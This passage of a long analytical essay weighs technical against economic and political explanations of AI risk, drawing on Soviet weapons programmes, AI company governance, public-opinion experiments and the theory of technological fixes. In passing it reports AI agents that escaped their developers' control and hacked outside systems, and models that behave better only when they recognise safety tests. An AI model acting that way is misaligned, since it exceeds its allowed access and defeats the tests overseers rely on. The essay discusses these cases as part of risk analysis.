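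A government that owned the project and cared equally about all its citizens would count more of the damage, but only the part inside its borders. Suppose its country has 4 per cent of the world's people, as the United States does, and suffers 4 per cent of the damage but keeps all the benefits. The government would accept any risk below about 33 per cent. Public ownership would reduce the externality but not remove it, and a rival abroad would give the government another reason to take the risk.

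The example assumes that the investors survive. If the catastrophe is human extinction, they lose their lives as well as their money, and few people would knowingly accept a high risk of that for any return. Lovely's argument works best for disasters that investors expect to escape or consider very unlikely.

Lovely's evidence suggests that both profit and rivalry drive companies. In 2023 Google rushed out its chatbot Bard after Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into a search engine, even though Google's own employees had called Bard "a pathological liar". A developer at another company told Lovely that the heads of AI companies seek profit mainly as a way to raise money, but that investors then press them for profit. Lovely also mentions people who want the glory of creating superintelligence, an ambition that would remain even if companies had no shareholders.

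His book *Obsolete*, published in September 2026, develops the point about work. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, he described AGI as a machine that makes labour rather than a mind like a person's. He calls the effort to build it the "Obsoleting Project" and says almost nobody wants it to succeed.

In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, a preview of his book, Lovely divides the alignment problem into four layers. Developers have to make AI do what they want, and they have to want the right things. Economic competition adds a third layer, because unregulated companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete. Rivalry between countries adds a fourth, which brings his view closer to his critics' view, since governments can race each other without shareholders.

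### Would governments hold back?

One critic replied to the Jacobin article online that the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalism, and did so no more safely than capitalist countries. The critic added that in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. In China, the state's concerns with security, control and growth drive much of the work on AI, and the critic saw no reason those concerns would fade without markets.

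Lovely answered that he had described the world as it is and made few claims about how another system would behave. Still, he thought it significant that all the leading developers were corporations. A company can concentrate on profit, and replacing workers is very profitable. A government has to balance growth and military strength against stability, popular support and its reputation abroad. It has more reason to hesitate, because AGI might increase growth and military strength at the expense of the other three.

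Another participant thought capitalism would develop AI faster because people who own computers receive the income from them, whereas a planner who spent a fifth of the national income on computers would gain little personally. This participant mostly approved of the faster development. The critic accepted that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but doubted that the difference was large enough to make the economic system the best way to understand the danger or the best place to intervene.

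How much a slower economy would help depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose capitalism would produce a dangerous AI system in 10 years and a slower economy would take 20. If alignment research takes 5 years, it would be finished in time under either economy, and if it takes 40, under neither. If it takes 15, it would be finished in time only under the slower economy. But a slower economy might also make slower progress on alignment, since its researchers would have weaker models to study.

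Soviet history gives some idea of how a planned economy might have handled AI. The online essay *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* recounts that in 1989 a visitor could recognise Soviet citizens' cars by their missing windscreen wipers. Thieves took the wipers, and planners hadn't worked out how many spares people would need. Yet the same economy had built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. It was good at concentrating resources on one big project, even though it failed to supply many of the small things people wanted.

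Training a very capable model is one big project, but the chips for it come from a network of specialised suppliers that planners would have found much harder to organise. Soviet computer makers spent much of the 1970s copying American IBM machines. A Soviet AI programme would probably have come later, which supports the claim about speed but isn't evidence that the programme would have been careful.

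### Competition as such

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander blames competition itself. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and the poet Allen Ginsberg had used the name for the destructive side of modern society. Alexander describes a general pattern in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who refuse lose out, and once everyone has made the sacrifice, the advantage disappears and they are all worse off.

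One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. A filter costs a farm $300 a month, and every farm without one lowers the earnings of all the farms by $1. If *k* farms have no filter, monthly profits are

- 700 − *k* for a farm with a filter
- 1,000 − *k* for a farm without one.

Switching off a filter adds one to *k*, so a farmer who does it gains $299 whatever the others do. If all the farmers therefore switch off their filters, each earns nothing instead of the $700 they would earn with every filter running.

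The calculation is the same whether the farms belong to 1,000 villages or 1,000 government departments, as long as each keeps its own earnings. A single owner of the whole lake, private or public, would leave the filters on. Alexander counts capitalism as one case of this pattern, alongside arms races and competition for scientific prestige.

Critics of capitalism could point out that the tycoon might still pump waste into the river below the lake, where it harmed only other people. One owner has no reason to foul their own water, but they can still shift costs onto outsiders, as in Kapp's theory. The two theories therefore disagree most clearly about these arrangements for building AI:

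| Who builds very capable AI | If profit is the main source of danger | If rivalry is the main source |
|---|---|---|
| One private company without rivals | Still dangerous | Much safer |
| Several competing state laboratories | Much safer | Still dangerous |

Both causes can operate at once, in which case ending either one would help but not be enough. Alexander hopes people will build a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end destructive competition. He diagnoses a social problem but puts much of his hope in a technical remedy, whereas MIRI combines a technical diagnosis with a social remedy.

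### Weapons without shareholders

State laboratories have competed before, though to build weapons. Stalin gave the Soviet atomic bomb top priority two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, and his scientists tested one in August 1949. Their plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, poured radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. In 1957 a waste tank there exploded. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away but didn't publicly admit the accident until 1989.

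This is good evidence that governments will take enormous risks with no prospect of profit. But it is a poor comparison of capitalism with socialism, because the American bomb was also a government project. DuPont built and ran the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Hanford also released radioactive material into the air and a river, and many of the records stayed secret until 1986. Both bomb projects combined state control, secrecy and fear of an enemy, even though the two economies differed greatly.

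A defender of Lovely could say that the Soviet Union raced only because a capitalist country threatened it. That may be partly true, but it explains Soviet behaviour by rivalry and leaves open whether two socialist powers would have trusted each other. China and the Soviet Union fought along their border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons.

Biological weapons allow a better comparison because the American and Soviet governments made different choices. President Richard Nixon ended his country's programme in 1969. Three years later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Part of the programme used Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines, as cover.

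In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, and officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Ken Alibek, a former senior official at the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it.

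The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes were both run by states and not for profit, and the Cold War continued throughout, so none of these factors explains why only the United States stopped. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. This is consistent with Alexander's theory, because competitors have no reason to make a sacrifice that doesn't help them win.

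Secrecy probably matters more on the Soviet side. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and nobody in Sverdlovsk could ask a newspaper or a member of parliament what the laboratory did. In the United States, journalists and members of Congress had been asking about chemical and biological weapons, especially after thousands of sheep died near an army nerve gas test in Utah in 1968. This partly supports Lovely's claim about governments, but only for governments whose citizens can find out what they are doing. It is also only one comparison, and a single leak can't show whether Soviet laboratories were generally more careless than American ones.

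### State direction and private rivalry in China

China's AI industry might seem to show how AI develops when a state rather than a market directs it. In 2017 the government published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Public funds help pay for chip factories and computing centres, and since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public.

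But many of China's leading developers are private companies that compete fiercely. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders around the world. When DeepSeek offered a very cheap model in May 2024, its competitors cut their prices within weeks, and Alibaba reduced the price of one model by 97 per cent. China has more state direction than the United States, but it keeps private ownership, profit and domestic competition. Many Chinese developers are also less secretive and let anyone download their models, while the leading American companies mostly don't release their best ones for download.

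Lovely notes that China regulated AI faster than any other major country. This fits his view that governments worry about stability, though China's early rules dealt more with what chatbots could say than with the risk of people losing control of them.

The two countries also influence each other too much to count as separate experiments. Altman told American senators in 2023 that if the United States slowed down, "China or somebody else" might make faster progress. A Chinese official can make the same argument about the United States. Lovely also cites interviews from that year in which Chinese researchers said their models were at least two or three years behind American ones. The political scientists who interviewed them expected an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese developers relied heavily on research from abroad. If they were right, Chinese AI advanced faster partly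 because of American companies.

### What a company's charter can change

OpenAI has tried several ways of limiting the profit motive. When the original non-profit set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had invested. Someone who invested £10 million could take out at most £1 billion, and the non-profit would receive anything beyond the limits. In This Is Hell!'s interview *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely objected that no mechanism ensured the public would benefit from this money.

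Altman defended limits of this kind in 2021, when he said of very powerful AI, "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". In October 2025 Lovely reported that regulators had agreed to let OpenAI drop the caps and restructure as a for-profit company, subject to conditions. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint its directors.

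The non-profit's legal power had already proved hard to use. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to him and all OpenAI's employees, and most of them threatened to leave. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal disrupted a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board couldn't make much use of its authority when the staff could leave for Microsoft. But according to the reporting Lovely cites, it had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of an immediate safety concern, so investors didn't overrule a decision about a dangerous model.

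It is hard to tell from OpenAI's history whether the profit motive made it less cautious. In early 2019, as a non-profit, it at first withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. By 2025 its ownership had changed, but it also had stronger rivals and far more capable models, and it published less about how they worked. OpenAI had also taken on investors to pay for the computing power that better models needed, so the technology helped to determine the ownership, and the profit motive wasn't an independent cause.

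Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. This structure changes who appoints the directors and what they may consider, but Anthropic still has private investors, commercial secrets and competitors.

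In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause training despite this structure. At the end of that month, the American government banned it from government contracts as a threat to the supply chain. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance and for certain autonomous weapons. A private company wanted stricter limits than an elected government did. A simple profit motive doesn't easily explain the refusal, although a reputation for restraint may attract customers and employees. We can't tell how much the trust influenced either decision, because a company with the same founders and ordinary shareholders might have made the same choices.

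### A public model

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. They also published its training data and methods, and anyone may use the model, even commercially. Its developers have no shareholders to pay and don't need to keep customers. They chose to leave out text from websites whose owners had asked that it not be used for training, which may have excluded some useful data.

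They did so with a system that poses little danger compared with the most capable ones. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for training a model as

6 × adjustable numbers in the model × pieces of text it learns from.

Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than three times as many, about 2 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-4 two and a half years earlier. Apertus is good evidence that a public body can build a useful, open model, but we can't tell from it whether its developers would stay as scrupulous if they led the world in AI and a foreign government threatened to overtake them.

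Public bodies can also have accidents with stronger AI systems. In August 2026 Lovely reported that the British government's AI Security Institute, like OpenAI, had lost control of AI agents that turned to hacking. The institute doesn't sell AI, so it had no commercial reason to be careless, though it tests models that companies built.

### Too few cases, too closely connected

| Comparison | What changes | What stays much the same |
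|---|---|---|
| Soviet and American nuclear programmes | The surrounding economy | State control, rivalry, secrecy, little or no profit |
| Soviet and American biological weapons after 1969 | Secrecy and public scrutiny, as well as the economy | State ownership, rivalry, no profit motive |
| Chinese and American AI | State direction and some secrecy | Profit, mostly private ownership, rivalry |
| OpenAI in early 2019 and late 2025 | Profit, ownership, rivalry, secrecy and capability | The stated mission |
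| Anthropic and an ordinary company | Directors' duties and who appoints them | Profit, private investors, rivalry, secrecy |
| Apertus and a leading company's model | Profit, ownership, rivalry, secrecy and capability | The basic way of training the model |

If profit, private ownership, rivalry and secrecy were each either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations. History provides only a few of them, and more than one thing differs in each of these comparisons. The cases also affect one another. American and Soviet leaders watched each other's weapons, Chinese developers learned from American research, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

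The Soviet programmes show that capitalism isn't the only system under which people build catastrophic technology carelessly, and Nixon's decision shows that a rival doesn't always force a country to continue. But six loosely matched comparisons can't measure how much profit adds to the danger. Profit could add a great deal by bringing money into AI sooner and letting owners ignore other people's losses, even if rival governments would eventually build the same systems.

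The most useful case we lack is a public laboratory with models as capable as OpenAI's, openly published safety tests and a serious foreign rival. If it kept shortening its tests whenever the rival advanced, that would support Alexander's theory. If it regularly took the time to finish them when private companies with the same rival didn't, Lovely's case against profit would be much stronger, unless the laboratory did so because it was open to outside scrutiny.

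## Who gains authority and attention when AI risk is called technical or social?

Critics of the technical framing object that it lets AI researchers and companies decide questions of value as well as technical ones. A water engineer can work out how high a wall must be to hold back the worst flood in a century, but has no special right to decide whether the town should pay for that wall, build a lower one or move the houses. An article in The Conversation says, "Technologists shouldn't be the ones deciding what risks and which values count." Pueyo made partly the same complaint about technocratic writing on superintelligence.

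### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, direct this criticism at researchers who study existential risks, roughly the dangers of human extinction or permanent ruin. They argue that the field's most influential writers, including Bostrom, hold three uncommon beliefs: technology should let people become more than human, the best future has the most total wellbeing, and the distant future matters overwhelmingly. Under Bostrom's original definition, never reaching full technological development would be an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of sustainable, equal life without major new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

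These beliefs affect policy because there could be so many future people. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ if humanity never leaves Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save, on average,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives.

That is ten billion, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who trusted the calculation could use it to justify almost any emergency measure. Bostrom has described one such measure, a worldwide surveillance system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, as a defence against inventions that would otherwise destroy civilisation.

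Cremer and Kemp also think the field considers too few remedies. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord named AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. He recommended research on aligned AI rather than delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp suspect that such writers assume nobody can stop a useful technology. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used as a weapon in Vietnam. A 1976 convention banned its military use and seems to have curtailed the research. But weather weapons, like the biological weapons Nixon renounced, may have been easy to give up because they added little military power.

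The criticism fits some people who fear AI much better than others. People can worry about a technology that might kill people alive now without holding an unusual philosophy. Not everyone who fears AI rules out stopping, either, since MIRI wants a halt.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on researchers' proposals and approve or reject them. They argue that everyone's future is at stake, that diverse groups make better judgments than uniform ones, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate policies that might kill them.

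A varied group can estimate a risk more accurately than a group of like-minded experts, even if its members are individually less accurate. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 20 per cent. Three like-minded experts guess 30, 31 and 32 per cent, so they are wrong by about 11 points each, and so is their average. Three very different people guess 5, 15 and 40 per cent. Individually they are wrong by about 13 points on average, but their errors cancel and the average of their guesses is exactly right. This only works if people err in different directions, and they may not do so about AI, because millions of them may have learned about it from the same few films.

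Voters' self-interest protects them best from dangers that fall on them. It does less for foreigners, who have no vote in the matter.

### Six problems with one name

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation that wants AI to serve human autonomy and flourishing, objects to the phrase "the alignment problem". People use it for at least six different problems:

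- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- getting AI to do the tasks it is given well
- protecting people's ability to act for themselves
- teaching AI what people value
- making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society.

The shared name can give a company more credit than it has earned. If its chatbot gets better at following instructions, the company can announce progress on alignment even if it has done nothing about AI takeover or AI's effects on society.

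Grietzer also doubts that the public's job of choosing values can be neatly separated from the engineers' job of putting them into the machine, because a training method may suit some goals better than others. For example, asking people to compare two answers can teach a chatbot to be polite, but it is a poor way to teach the chatbot to leave its users more independent after a year, because nobody comparing the answers can see that far ahead. An engineer who picks this method has made some values easier to choose than others, perhaps without noticing. Legislators who want a real choice may therefore have to get involved before developers settle on a method.

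Grietzer doesn't dismiss engineering. A company can pass its profit motive on to an AI only if it can at least partly control the AI, so the institute's worries about markets assume some technical success. Grietzer also warns that people who look only at current harms may miss technical dangers. For instance, training an AI to understand social situations may also make it better at manipulating people.

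### Faith in the market

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks that even perfectly safe AGI would disappoint. In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a New York Times essay, he uses "A.G.I.-ism" to mean the belief that AGI is inevitable and, if safe, good for everyone. He argues that this belief repeats three neoliberal assumptions: that private firms do better than public bodies, that people should adapt to their circumstances rather than change them, and that efficiency matters more than other social aims.

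Morozov's main example is Uber, which offered very cheap rides at its investors' expense and courted cities that wanted a substitute for public transport. When the investors demanded returns, Uber raised its prices, and people who had come to rely on it were stuck. He expects AI companies to do the same to hospitals and welfare offices. His example of adaptation is a scheme that rewarded Chicago commuters for avoiding rush hour. He thinks it took the place of paying for a better subway.

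All of this could happen even if the technology worked exactly as intended, which is a good argument that safety isn't enough, but not an argument against safety research. Unaffordable fares and driverless taxis that run red lights, for example, are different problems. Morozov leaves open whether AGI could be an existential threat. He would rather have a "Manhattan Project" for culture and education, which might well make people wiser but wouldn't stop a company in another country from building AGI.

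### The right to decide and the need for engineers

The critics are right that technologists should not choose whose values count. If researchers estimate that a new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, their training does not settle whether other people should have to accept that chance. This argument is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if the researchers were wise and their estimate perfect.

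This doesn't mean technical work is misdirected. The town needs the engineer's calculations to choose a wall, and the wall then has to hold. Suppose a parliament decides that AI agents must never attack computers outside their task. OpenAI presumably wanted that too, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face. A law can change who sets the rules for agents, but developers still have to know how to make agents follow them. Even the article in The Conversation grants that alignment research may be useful.

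Someone who thinks the research is misdirected needs another premise, perhaps that it takes money from something better or helps companies sell dangerous products sooner. Either could be true, but neither follows from the point about legitimacy. Better engineering makes legitimacy matter more, because the choice of whom an AI obeys has little effect unless the AI reliably obeys somebody.

Moving decisions from companies to governments may also change less than critics hope. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the US government used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American AI firms ahead. If so, elected officials shared the companies' aims, and moving authority to Washington would not be enough for citizens.

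### When AI risk joins a political cause

The social framing, which traces AI risk mainly to ownership and power, also gives sociologists, unions and political campaigners more authority to speak about it. Cremer and Kemp use a definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and whose makeup would be unlikely in a random draw from the population. A committee of sociology professors would fit this definition as well as a committee of engineers would.

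The debate over AI risk could also become part of an older argument about capitalism. Walter Donway, replying to Morozov on the free-market website Econlib, complained that the essay's real target was capitalism, not AI. He spent much of his reply defending the record of free markets, including their part in the financial crisis of 2008, and said almost nothing about whether AI is dangerous. Lovely's phrase "capitalism versus humanity" would probably provoke the same response. CEPR (2023), a left-leaning American think tank, also objected to Morozov's essay, saying he had missed that governments always set the rules for private firms, for instance by granting patents and copyrights.

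Suppose 60 members of a 100-seat parliament would vote for compulsory safety tests, 35 from the left and 25 from the right. If campaigners combine the tests with public ownership of AI companies and 20 of the right-wing members drop out, 40 votes remain. For a majority, the campaigners then need 11 new votes from members who care about ownership but wouldn't have supported the tests alone. Even if they won, the state would take over the same models and the same imperfect training methods.

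This danger depends on how partisan the subject already is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI or thought it riskier were more likely to support regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference. But *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that political orientation was closely tied to views on regulation among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, and much less so among those who saw it as an opportunity. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so both findings may be right. That would be a problem for campaigners, because the people most likely to join them may also be the most divided by party.

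Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies four triggers that could make AI a partisan issue, based on a survey of 129 state legislators and a study of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

An earlier experiment is more encouraging for people who want to talk about social harm. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Compared with a control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and a story raised it by 34 per cent. Legislators responded as well to an ethical framing as to an economic one, and according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), party made no difference. Engaging with an email doesn't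 mean a legislator will vote for a law, but the result suggests that campaigners can talk about AI's harm to people without losing the attention of either party, at least if they don't also demand a new economic system.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say warnings about extinction draw attention away from biased algorithms, fake videos and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

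Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items differed in content but not in tone.

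The catastrophic items made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Belief about immediate harms | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
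| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even with no real effects, three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance. The fall didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, although that experiment had no British participants. All the groups in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

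This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle the question for institutions, because a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi did not test what legislators put on their agendas, what research funders pay for, or which problems companies assign staff to. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

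*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same reservation, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. There is little evidence about the people who write such plans. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political elites much less often than the public or AI experts.

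Spending figures are hard to interpret too. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a co-founder of Facebook and his wife, had granted for work on potential risks from AI. These grants drew money away from present AI harms only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it on them, and it might have bought malaria nets instead.

### Which warnings move people?

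Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst. Those about inequality were also weak, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to them more than other age groups.

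So both camps' favourite themes did badly. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, and their method only ranks messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message might not persuade anyone to sign anything. They take extinction seriously and hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for broader rules. But this could create a distraction of the opposite kind if governments responded with a law on children's chatbots that did nothing about AI agents breaking into other companies.

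The study also doesn't compare technical with social explanations. Someone warning about extinction or jobs can blame either bad engineering or greedy investors. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made that comparison directly. In a simple experiment, researchers could describe the Hugging Face break-in to all participants, blame unreliable training methods in one version and commercial haste in the other, and then ask who should decide what happens next.

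## Which framing gives better guidance for action?

Most of the equipment needed to replace coal power and petrol cars is already on sale, so a government that wants to cut those emissions knows what to buy. But nobody has a method for making a superintelligence do what people intend. O'Neill and colleagues accept both points. On climate change they write, "The issue isn't knowledge, it's action", and they describe alignment as a major safety problem without a current solution. Yet they recommend much the same economic reforms for both problems.

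### From climate to AI

Economic and political change alone wouldn't make AI safe, because engineers don't know how to align a superintelligence. People who apply the lesson of climate change to AI tend to overlook this. They reason that countries could cut emissions much faster with the tools they have, so the main obstacle must be economic and political, and that AI must need the same remedy because the same kind of economy builds it. But a country that removed every incentive to burn coal could start ordering wind turbines the next day, while removing every incentive to rush AI would only give engineers more time to look for an alignment method.

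The difference matters less for the AI that companies already sell. OpenAI already had the monitors it failed to use before the Hugging Face break-in, just as the Chinese power stations had scrubbers that sat idle. Somebody has to require such tools and check that they are switched on.

It also matters less if people decide not to build a superintelligence at all. A country that shuts its coal plants needs another way to power its hospitals, which is why climate policy depends heavily on substitutes. AI is an easier problem than climate change in this respect, because nobody relies on a superintelligence yet. A country that decides against one has nothing to replace, though it gives up benefits it had hoped for and investors lose money.

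A lack of technology can itself be a reason for political action. Governments could pay for alignment research as they once paid to make solar panels cheap, but they would find it harder to tell whether the research had worked. A buyer can test a solar panel by measuring the electricity it produces, whereas a model that passes every test may have learned only to behave well during tests. The history of climate action is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers will find an alignment method, but better evidence about whether companies would use one.

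### Weinberg's shortcut

The American physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) that social problems are hard because solving one means persuading many people to change their behaviour. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that organising the Manhattan Project was relatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He therefore looked for "Quick Technological Fixes", which would either remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes or make it easier to solve.

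One of his examples was birth control. A woman has to remember to take the pill every day, but she has to decide to use an intra-uterine device only once. Another came from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who argued that making cars safer would reduce road deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully.

Weinberg preferred technology because it avoids the need to persuade the public, but this reason applies only partly to AI. A campaign for smaller families may have to reach hundreds of millions of people, whereas a few companies and perhaps two governments largely determine how fast the most capable AI advances. Their leaders are hard to persuade because they have so much to gain and don't trust one another, and avoiding the need to persuade the public doesn't remove either difficulty.

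Weinberg himself called technological solutions "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they may hold only for a while, and said they tend to replace one social problem with another. His main example was the hydrogen bomb. He thought it was the nearest thing to a technological fix for war, because it frightened leaders without making them any more tolerant. But he considered the resulting peace fragile and wanted a second fix, civil defence, to steady it. He was also too hopeful about timing. He expected huge nuclear desalination plants on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years, but countries built almost none.

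He concluded that technology would never replace social change but could give society more time to achieve it. An alignment method that worked on today's agents but failed on a superintelligence could do the same, provided companies used the time for research. If they took it as permission to build the next model sooner, society would have less time.

### Three rules for a fix that works

In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke asks how to recognise the problems that suit Weinberg's approach. He finds an answer in a 2008 *Nature* article by the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson, who compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Hill observes in *Three rules for technological fixes* that both subjects have attracted a great deal of research, but the research on vaccines has achieved far more.

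Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises the conditions under which Sarewitz and Nelson expect a fix to work:

- The technology itself contains most of the link between cause and effect.
- People can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
- Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

A vaccine works mainly inside the body, so it can protect a child even if the clinic is badly run. A reading method depends much more on the teacher. An aligned model resembles a vaccine in one way, because every copy has the same training wherever it is used. But developers often know that a training method improved a model's behaviour without knowing exactly what it changed inside the model. Großmann also cites research by Dev and colleagues (2026), who found that people can remove the safety training from downloadable models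 fairly easily. Unlike a vaccine's protection, the protection in those models depends on each user leaving the training in place.

The second rule is about measurement. Researchers can test a vaccine by counting who falls ill. For flattery or jailbreaks, alignment researchers have something similar, and Chen and colleagues could rank training methods by their test scores. Rare failures are harder to measure. If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is

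(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model has a probability *p* of failing each test, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure might therefore still fail three times in every 10,000 uses. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

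Even that calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often in safety tests. Their scores may have improved more than their behaviour did. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. If an AI misbehaved only after it could no longer be stopped, observing it in use would reveal the problem too late to prevent a disaster.

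Companies already train models on ratings of their answers, which gives alignment a technical core of sorts. Researchers keep improving this method but disagree about whether it will work for much more capable systems. Sarewitz and Nelson point out that the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, not from basic research, so perhaps alignment will also work before anyone fully understands it. But doctors could learn from a bad vaccine, whereas MIRI expects nobody to survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

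In 2024, a group led by David Dalrymple proposed a different core that would combine a model of the world, a precise definition of safety and a program that checks whether an AI's actions satisfy the definition. This would follow the first rule more closely than today's training does, because the checker would contain the reason for trusting the system. Großmann objects that the guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world, and the world keeps changing.

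Under these rules, research on the familiar faults of today's models looks promising, and research on aligning superintelligence doesn't. When a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz advises funders to expect success only in the long term and accept a significant chance of failure. Such research can still be worth funding, but the chance of failure is a reason not to build a superintelligence on the assumption that the research will succeed in time.

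Most social remedies would do no better under the same rules. Nobody has a standard method for removing the profit motive from an industry, or an agreed measure of whether a society controls its technology, and the result of any reform depends heavily on who carries it out. In these respects, transforming an economy is like teaching children to read. The rules are also only a rough guide. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) call the original version a broad heuristic with advantages and disadvantages, and suggest using the rules to screen technologies as one part of a longer policy process.

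### Why technical and social gains multiply

Suppose a good outcome from very capable AI requires three things. Researchers have to find an alignment method, developers have to use it, and the benefits have to reach people without anyone turning the AI against them. If the invented probabilities of these are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance of a good outcome is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20.

A research programme that raises the first probability to 0.7 raises the chance of a good outcome to 0.28. A law that raises the second to 0.7 does exactly as much. Together they give

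0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392.

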